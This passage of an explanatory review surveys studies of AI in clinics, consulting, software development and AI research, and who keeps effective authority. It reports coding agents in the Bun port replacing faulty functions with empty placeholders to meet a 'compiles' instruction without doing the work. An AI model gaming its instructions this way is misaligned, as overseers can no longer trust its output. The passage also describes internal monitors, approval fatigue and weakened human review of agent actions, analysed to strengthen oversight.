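Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, followed real patients and so could track whether they recovered, which studies of written cases can't do. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship, provide most of the care there. A tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she can then change her decision or leave it as it is, so she keeps formal authority.

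*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had an AI decision-support tool with 18,990 visits to clinicians who didn't. Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which came from clinicians with the tool. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters, who agreed only fairly well on what counted as an error.

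In the first weeks, the tool made little difference to how clinicians dealt with serious concerns. Some 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded the alerts without showing them. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed enthusiastic clinicians to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent in the first month, which could easily have been chance, and 13 per cent afterwards.

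Measuring clinicians by their unresolved alerts also gives them a reason to comply when they disagree. One clinician complained that the tool objected to injections even when it was in the notes that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. If she had changed the prescription to improve her rate, Penda would have recorded this as a success.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used nearly the same tool. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinician did not.

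After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. The adjusted estimate favours the tool although the raw figures don't, probably because some clinics saw far more patients in one group than the other. One clinic had 585 patients in the comparison group and 90 in the group with the tool. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a small effect harder to detect.

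The clinicians' documented decisions improved with the tool. When experts reviewed 2,000 records, the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases.

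In at least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses, the clinician must have followed only part of the advice, because there were only 195 full acceptances and 232 refusals in total. For example, she might have ordered the test that the tool suggested but kept the wrong prescription. Penda used no extra incentives to promote the tool in this trial, so the clinicians responded much as they would in ordinary work.

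Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which the tool seems to have helped. Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh in an infant's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a defect. She says that without the tool she would have missed the problem and sent the child home. But the software couldn't have heard the murmur, so the diagnosis depended on both the clinician and the tool. Neither Penda study tested the AI alone, which would have been hard because the model got its information about patients from the clinicians' notes.

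Doctors don't always use what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used it, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it also means the chatbot had no detectable effect on the doctors' decisions.

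### Members of the public

People without medical training have more trouble deciding what to tell a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten written scenarios. The participants had to name the conditions that might be causing them and make the final choice about what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a health website.

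When the researchers gave them the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do and were worse at naming conditions, as the comparison group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant one.

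Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see where the information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

With GPT-4o, accuracy fell by about 29 percentage points before the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and by more than 31 further points between the conversation and the participant's answer.

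The first loss came partly from what participants left out. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

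The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they chose only slightly better than they would have at random. The scoring made this loss look somewhat larger, because it required only one correct condition and participants listed fewer conditions than the models mentioned.

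The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore overestimate how well it works. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will help real users.

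### Consultants and their working styles

A model can improve people's work on one task and worsen it on another that looks equally difficult. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied this uneven boundary between what a model does well and what it does badly, called the "jagged technological frontier", with 758 people at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used the model completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that was 40 per cent higher in quality than those without it. On a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct.

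The consultants used GPT-4, so the boundary between tasks AI can and can't do well has since moved. It is still hard to recognise, because a model can write equally well on both sides of it. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute warns in its summary of the experiment that polished output is not the same as sound reasoning.

*Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, compared the working styles of the 244 consultants described earlier. Centaurs, who kept control of the work, were the most accurate, while self-automators were the fastest, according to AllMind's summary. Centaurs and cyborgs both produced more persuasive work than self-automators. Centaurs also deepened their knowledge of the subject, and cyborgs became better at using AI, but self-automators gained neither kind of skill.

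Working closely with the model didn't always protect cyborgs from its mistakes. In Fortune (2026), the researchers describe some of these consultants following common advice and asking the model to check its own work, then accepting its confident defence of a wrong answer. The check failed because the same model had produced both the answer and the defence.

The consultants chose their styles, and the sample was narrow, as On EdTech (2026) notes. The centaurs may therefore have been more accurate because of abilities they already had. A consultant who already knew how to solve the problem had less reason to let the model do it, and would probably have done well without AI. Only an experiment that randomly assigned the styles could show whether telling everyone to work like a centaur would improve accuracy.

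MIT Sloan reports a suggestion that companies could have people answer questions before they start talking to the model, which would make them think about the problem first. This would be easier to test.

### Teams with an AI member

Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) tested AI agents as teammates rather than as advisers. Human-only and human-AI teams made advertisements on a purpose-built platform. Human-AI teams produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, while human-only teams produced better images. The advertisements then ran on the social network X, where users saw them about 5 million times. Better text increased the share of people who clicked and the time they spent looking, and better images lowered the cost per click.

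If an agent raises one person's output by 50 per cent, it replaces only half of a second person's work. Two people who make ten advertisements each produce 20 together, whereas one person with an agent produces 15. An employer might still prefer one person with an agent if the agent costs much less than half a salary.

Human-AI teams whose messages kept to the task were more productive and made advertisements that were better on every measure, and their work remained varied. Personal conversation was associated with lower productivity and quality in human-AI teams, but it made human-only teams more productive. Habits that help people work together may therefore not help them work with an agent.

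The experiment compared an AI teammate with a human one, so it doesn't show what an agent would have made alone. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a related study that Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute summarises, claims that AI can help one person produce work as good as a team's, but that doesn't show what an agent would have made alone either. An advocate of replacement will ask whether an agent that can replace one of two people could also replace the other.

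### Why people made the result better or worse

The clearest evidence that people reject good advice comes from the Kenyan trial, because the experts judged both the alert and the clinician's response to it. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study also left correct suggestions out of their answers, although they may have failed to recognise them rather than rejected them. Rejection might also explain the results of the 2023 trial of GPT-4, but nobody tested this.

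People accepted bad advice in the study of skin conditions, and the cyborg consultants accepted it even after asking the model to check its output. Accepting bad advice probably also explains much of the 19-point loss at Boston Consulting Group, since consultants without GPT-4 did better on the same task. Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice need opposite corrections. Telling the clinicians in Kenya to trust the model more would have helped, but telling these consultants the same thing would have made them less accurate.

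Failing to convey the facts is a different problem, and taking the final decision away from the person wouldn't solve it. If a patient never mentions that his headache began suddenly, a model that decides alone will miss the haemorrhage, just as a model that advises him might. The model could do better by asking how the headache began, and the patient could still make the decision himself.

These studies give less evidence of what people contribute. People working alone made better images than human-AI teams did, and some of Bean and colleagues' participants steered the conversation away from a model's mistakes. In medicine, people may contribute most by collecting the facts, which involves examining the patient and noticing what matters. Tests of AI alone usually don't measure this contribution because someone has already written down the facts for the model.

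### Access to AI and the right to decide

None of the main studies randomly assigned the right to make the final decision.

| Study | Participants | What differed between them | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 doctors | Access to GPT-4 | Doctor |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 doctors | Whether the doctor or the AI answered first | Doctor |
| Korom and colleagues | 106 clinicians | Access to AI Consult | Clinician |
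| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinical officers | Access to AI Consult | Clinician |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 members of the public | Access to one of three models | Participant |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | Access to GPT-4 | Consultant |
| Randazzo and colleagues | 244 consultants | The working style they chose | Consultant |

Everett and colleagues came closest to varying the decision process, but they changed only whether the doctor or the model gave an opinion first. The consultants' working styles differed in who actually controlled the work, but the consultants chose those styles themselves.

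Goh, Everett, Bean and their colleagues also tested the AI alone, which gives some idea of what would happen if it made the decision. On their written cases, accepting the AI's answers would have scored at least as high on average as letting the person decide. But no one's care depended on the answers, and the AI received a complete description of each case, which someone would have to prepare in a real clinic.

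The existing trials can't show whether giving clinicians the final say helps or harms patients, because every clinician in them had it. A new trial could test this by giving every clinician the same tool and varying only what happens when they disagree with it. Penda, for example, could let some clinicians dismiss a red alert on their own, as they do now, and require others to get a colleague's agreement first. For a third group, the tool's recommendation would take effect unless a senior doctor overruled it. Researchers could then compare patients' recovery across the groups.

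## Who decides in software development and AI research

Programmers have handed over more of their decisions to AI than the clinicians in the medical trials, who had the final say over every patient. Many programmers now tell an AI agent what they want, let it write and test the code, and then look at the finished work.

### From writing code to setting tasks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how programming changed at the company. Engineers there wrote their code by hand until 2023, then began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and copying the useful ones into their files. From 2025 coding agents edited whole files, and by mid-2026 they were also running code and passing hours of work to other agents. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, came between handwritten code and agents. Programmers accept or reject each suggestion before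 it enters the program, whereas someone who gives an agent a task may not see the code until there are hundreds of lines of it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how people and its coding agent, Claude Code, divide decisions. The study used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and classify who made each one. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. They made only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. On average, each message from a person led to about ten actions by the agent. This division of decisions resembles that of the "cyborg" consultants, who chose what to do and let GPT-4 shape much of how they did it.

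These percentages don't weight decisions by importance, so a choice that shapes the whole product may count the same as one about the order of two tasks. They also exclude sessions in which agents ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use.

People who knew the subject well handed over more work per message and got better results. An expert's message set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged it successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices achieved this in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for intermediate users and above. But the model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so people whose sessions went smoothly may have looked more expert than they were.

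### The Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to manage memory themselves. Small mistakes in managing memory kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. In May 2026, Sumner had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

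He ran about 50 workflows. In a typical one, an agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning. At the peak, one engineer supervised about 64 agents working at once, all copies of Claude.

Sumner could not have read everything they wrote. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, and 11 days contain 264 hours, so he would have had to read

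1,009,272 / 264 ≈ 3,823 lines an hour,

or about 64 a minute, day and night. He read a lot of the new code beside the old, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and relied on Bun's tests for the rest. He kept the following decisions for himself:

- whether to rewrite Bun at all, and whether to use Rust, C++ or stricter rules for writing Zig
- whether to translate it piece by piece or all at once
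- how far the new version should differ from the old (as little as possible, with improvements left for later)
- what would count as success, which was that every existing test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted
- how the agents should work, including a trial on three files before the other 1,445
- when to change the agents' instructions
- when to merge the new code into the main version of Bun, and when to release it to users.

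The agents made most of the other choices. They translated each file, proposed how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling.

In one episode, Sumner's supervision affected the outcome. He had asked for code that compiled, and the agents began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders, which met the instruction without doing the work. They also wrote long comments to justify awkward workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and both practices stopped within a few hours. He had effective authority over thousands of lines of code he never read because he could change how the agents produced them.

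The port introduced 19 known regressions (faults in things that used to work), all of which Sumner's team has fixed. Several came from lines that look almost identical in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one case, Rust's finished builds skip a kind of check along with any work written inside it, so Bun stopped recording some files it needed to reload. Neither the tests nor the reviewing agents caught this. But the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig version. Willison (2026) found what looks like the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, which suggests that it is in real use.

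Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who was using an unreleased Anthropic model. He estimates that the work cost about $165,000 at public prices and would have taken three engineers a year by hand. At 250 working days a year, that is 750 days of human work, about 68 times the 11 days he spent. But nobody did the work by hand to test his estimate, and the comparison leaves out the security reviews and repairs that followed the merge.

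A translation is also unusually easy to delegate, because the old program already defined the right behaviour and Bun's tests contained more than a million separate checks of it. A team designing a new product has to keep deciding what the right behaviour is. The Bun port is therefore good evidence that one person can direct a very large piece of well-specified work, but much weaker evidence about work where people discover what they want along the way.

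### Whether programmers get more done

An early randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. METR recruited 16 developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks from their own projects. Willison noted the surprising gap between the developers' estimates and their actual times. The trial ran from February to June 2025, so the tools it tested are now old, and the developers already knew the code well.

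METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took. The trial therefore probably understates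 the gain, by an unknown amount.

Using a company's own records avoids the problem of relying on volunteers but has other problems. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the average of 21.2 in early 2025.

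Some of that increase might have happened without AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she began using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, from a version of this method that accounts for anything affecting the whole company in a given month. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. Because developers chose when to start and how much to use it, the researchers are more confident that AI helped than they are about the size of the gain. They add that the company was close to an ideal case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

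More code need not mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, by matching users of AI tools with similar developers. Autocomplete raised commits, the individual saved changes that make up a project, by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents, and 180 per cent with autonomous ones. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, according to the paper's abstract. App stores had somewhat more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

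Demirer and his co-authors explain the difference by human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can stand in for the other, at 0.25. Zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. A standard formula for output, with equal weights on AI effort A and human effort H, shows what 0.25 implies:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

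If AI effort (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, and A rises to 2.8 while H stays the same, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26 per cent. The equal weights are this reference's own assumption, and different weights would change that ceiling. Whatever the weights, the ceiling rises only if people put in more effort or their part of the work changes.

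An advocate of replacement would cite Amdahl's law and take this as a reason to remove people from the remaining steps. The study doesn't show whether that would work. Deciding whether a product is ready, for example, may delay a release but also prevent a bad one. Some of the gap may also be unrelated to people's work on the software, since writing more apps with AI doesn't give anyone more time to use them.

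### What happened to review

At the company that Hao He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. By April 2026, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests, going by the company's own labels. The company kept up mostly by having AI review pull requests as well.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | April 2026 |
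|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the company in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from roughly 11 to 99, while the number with a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65. So people were doing more careful reviewing, but it covered a much smaller share of the code. Towards the end of this period, the company also began letting some changes through on AI review and automatic approval, without a human decision.

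Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature there, though the researchers treat this comparison as only suggestive. They warn that these measures miss defects that surface late and code that is hard to maintain. Automated review also catches some things that people miss. According to Anthropic's own analysis of past failures of its website, an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. The company doesn't report how many false alarms this review would have raised.

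Other evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that it comes from a few people who submit a great deal. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of the research, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds than human-written code, but He and colleagues found no difference. The survey also describes a study in which people often steered the agent instead of checking its code independently. Steering can be a real form of control, as the Bun port shows, but it leaves open who checks the code. A separate question is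 whether approving a change without comment counts as making a decision.

### The laboratories' own measures

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Outsiders can't yet check most of them.

According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that an unreleased model had multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, notes that it is difficult to get accurate answers from surveys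 like this.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy, on which "leads" is the second-highest level. At that level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, it does large parts of the task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at one of these two levels, and none was fully autonomous. A headline such as Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* can suggest more independence than the scale describes.

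Anthropic calls the index a prototype. It calculated the percentages from internal messages and documents, using its own models to make the ratings. The figure is also weak evidence of how closely anyone supervised. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. A human may well have supervised each task by setting it and reading the result, but automated systems did nearly all the monitoring.

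In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's announcement therefore describes people who still choose the work and shape it while it is under way.

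The two companies measure different things, so their figures don't show which has automated more. Both had reasons to impress investors, and to reassure the public at a time when each had paused some of its own work over safety.

### Two tests of automated research

Two studies from the summer of 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI can do research by itself. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. A month later, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) reported that on seven research problems, the best methods from automated researchers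 beat ideas from 28 people.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Investigate two open-ended questions | Find methods for seven set problems |
| Standard | The judgement of the original authors | Performance against people's ideas |
| Result | Authors rejected both | Best automated methods won |

The results are compatible, because agents may be good at finding a method that does well on a given problem but poor at deciding what to look into in an open-ended investigation, which findings to trust and when to stop. An experiment in *When AI builds itself* fits this explanation. Anthropic asked how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and measured progress as the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time,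 using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Comparing the best methods also favours whoever can make more attempts. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of beating the best human idea, 100 independent attempts would have an 87 per cent chance of beating it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). Making many attempts works well when a score identifies the winner, but badly when an expert has to read every attempt to find it.

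The rejections are limited evidence too. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have undervalued a different approach. But the judges also knew the questions better than almost anyone else, so they were well placed to notice when an investigation had missed the point.

### Who should choose the questions

People chose the questions in both studies, so neither the agents' failure in the first nor their success in the second shows how well agents would choose questions themselves. A good research question has to be worth answering, and testing the answers can't measure that.

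Anthropic has come closer to testing the choice of direction, though only within a project. Its researchers found 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong turn during an investigation with Claude. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the person had done. It rated the best model's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the person's next step was strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

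The two figures together show how much depends on the choice of moments. If x is the share of moments at which the researcher is about to take a wrong turn, the model makes the better suggestion more than half the time only if

0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) > 0.5,

which requires x to be above 0.68. Few researchers are about to go wrong at two moments out of three. But the model wouldn't have to take over every choice to be useful. It could offer a second opinion at each step, and the researcher would benefit if she could tell the better suggestions from the worse ones.

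Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's judgement about goals still has large gaps, but gives two reasons not to find this reassuring. First, most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so research could speed up greatly even if people still chose every direction. Second, judgement about research may turn out to be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The first reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on a forecast about judgement. It is also compatible with people continuing to choose the questions, since Anthropic says this takes up only a small part of the work.

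A direct test would be to let people choose the questions for half of a research budget and AI choose them for the other half. The same agents would investigate all the questions, and a few years later experts would rate the results without knowing who had chosen each question. If the AI's questions led to more valuable discoveries, laboratories would have a good reason to take its suggestions seriously.

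The experts would still need a standard of value, and people disagree about what AI research is for. Mint reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. A model might one day predict accurately what doubling that share would achieve and how much it would slow the company's other research, but someone would still have to decide whether the added safety was worth the delay. Anthropic's managers make that decision today, although much of the risk falls on people outside the company.

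## Whether a person who approves is still deciding

Many coding agents ask for permission before they delete a file or run a command. The user who grants it has formal authority over the action, but effective authority only if she would have refused a bad request. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise machines tend to lose the ability to do so.

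Engineers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An operator who only watches gets out of practice and forgets how the process behaves. She also lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which operators who ran plants by hand used to build up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Yet she has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and she needs more skill than usual.

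After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where almost nothing happens. Making her keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She can judge whether they look acceptable, but not whether each one is right.

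### How a person can lose influence while keeping the right to refuse

Bainbridge's operators saw too few events, but people who use agents often see too many requests. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add refunds to a shop's billing program. She could lose her influence in the following way.

1. The agent offers her two designs. She picks one, but a third that she would have preferred never appears.
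2. The agent recommends a design before she has thought about the problem, so she starts from its answer.
3. It asks her to approve forty commands, almost all of them harmless.
4. She stops reading the requests closely and misses the one that matters.
5. After a year of this she has written little code herself, and can't recognise a mistake even when she looks for one.

She could have refused at any point, so her formal authority never changed.

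*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that reports no new experiment, applies decades of research on automation to this situation. Mitchell and her co-authors argue that agents show people what the agents' designers chose to show, and that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would then do. They also cite evidence of anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

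Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how often agents frame the options. When its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work on its own, the most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This choice gives the user some influence, but, as with Loom's branches, only to the extent that the options differ.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired people approve text that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that write more of that text, and people will then examine the work even less. The paper doesn't show that this has happened.

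### Adopting the AI's answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which means handing over a limited task, such as finding a route, while still reasoning about the rest. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total.

In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Shaw and Nave randomly gave two-thirds of them access to a chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others. Participants could ignore the chatbot and always submitted the final answer themselves. People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. Those with it got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per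 cent when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent.

Because Shaw and Nave assigned the errors at random, the experiment is good evidence that the chatbot's mistakes caused people's mistakes, but weaker evidence that using the chatbot was unwise. If the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it still averaged about 51 per cent correct, slightly more than those working alone.

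People may also stop recognising when they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the time, and those who could ask it for advice declined 3 per cent. In another, the advice appeared automatically, and the rate fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent.

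Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for saying "I don't know". When the researchers repeated these terms before every question, people with AI asked for advice less often, were right 16 per cent of the time instead of 11, and said "I don't know" 8 per cent of the time instead of 2. People without AI still said "I don't know" far more often, 41 per cent of the time under the same terms.

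Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants couldn't easily have known that. Someone who has usually found chatbots accurate might reasonably trust one about a film she barely remembers. The experiments show that people defer to AI even when it is wrong, but they don't measure how often it misleads people in ordinary use.

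Evidence from ordinary use is observational. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and others of real conversations with Claude, which found patterns of "disempowerment", in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality. The users rated these conversations favourably. The study can't show what they would have believed without Claude, but it suggests that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether someone is still using their own judgement.

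### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" as when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission requests switched off.

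These figures come from ordinary use and don't measure how many requests people should have refused. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared on screen in place of one request. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

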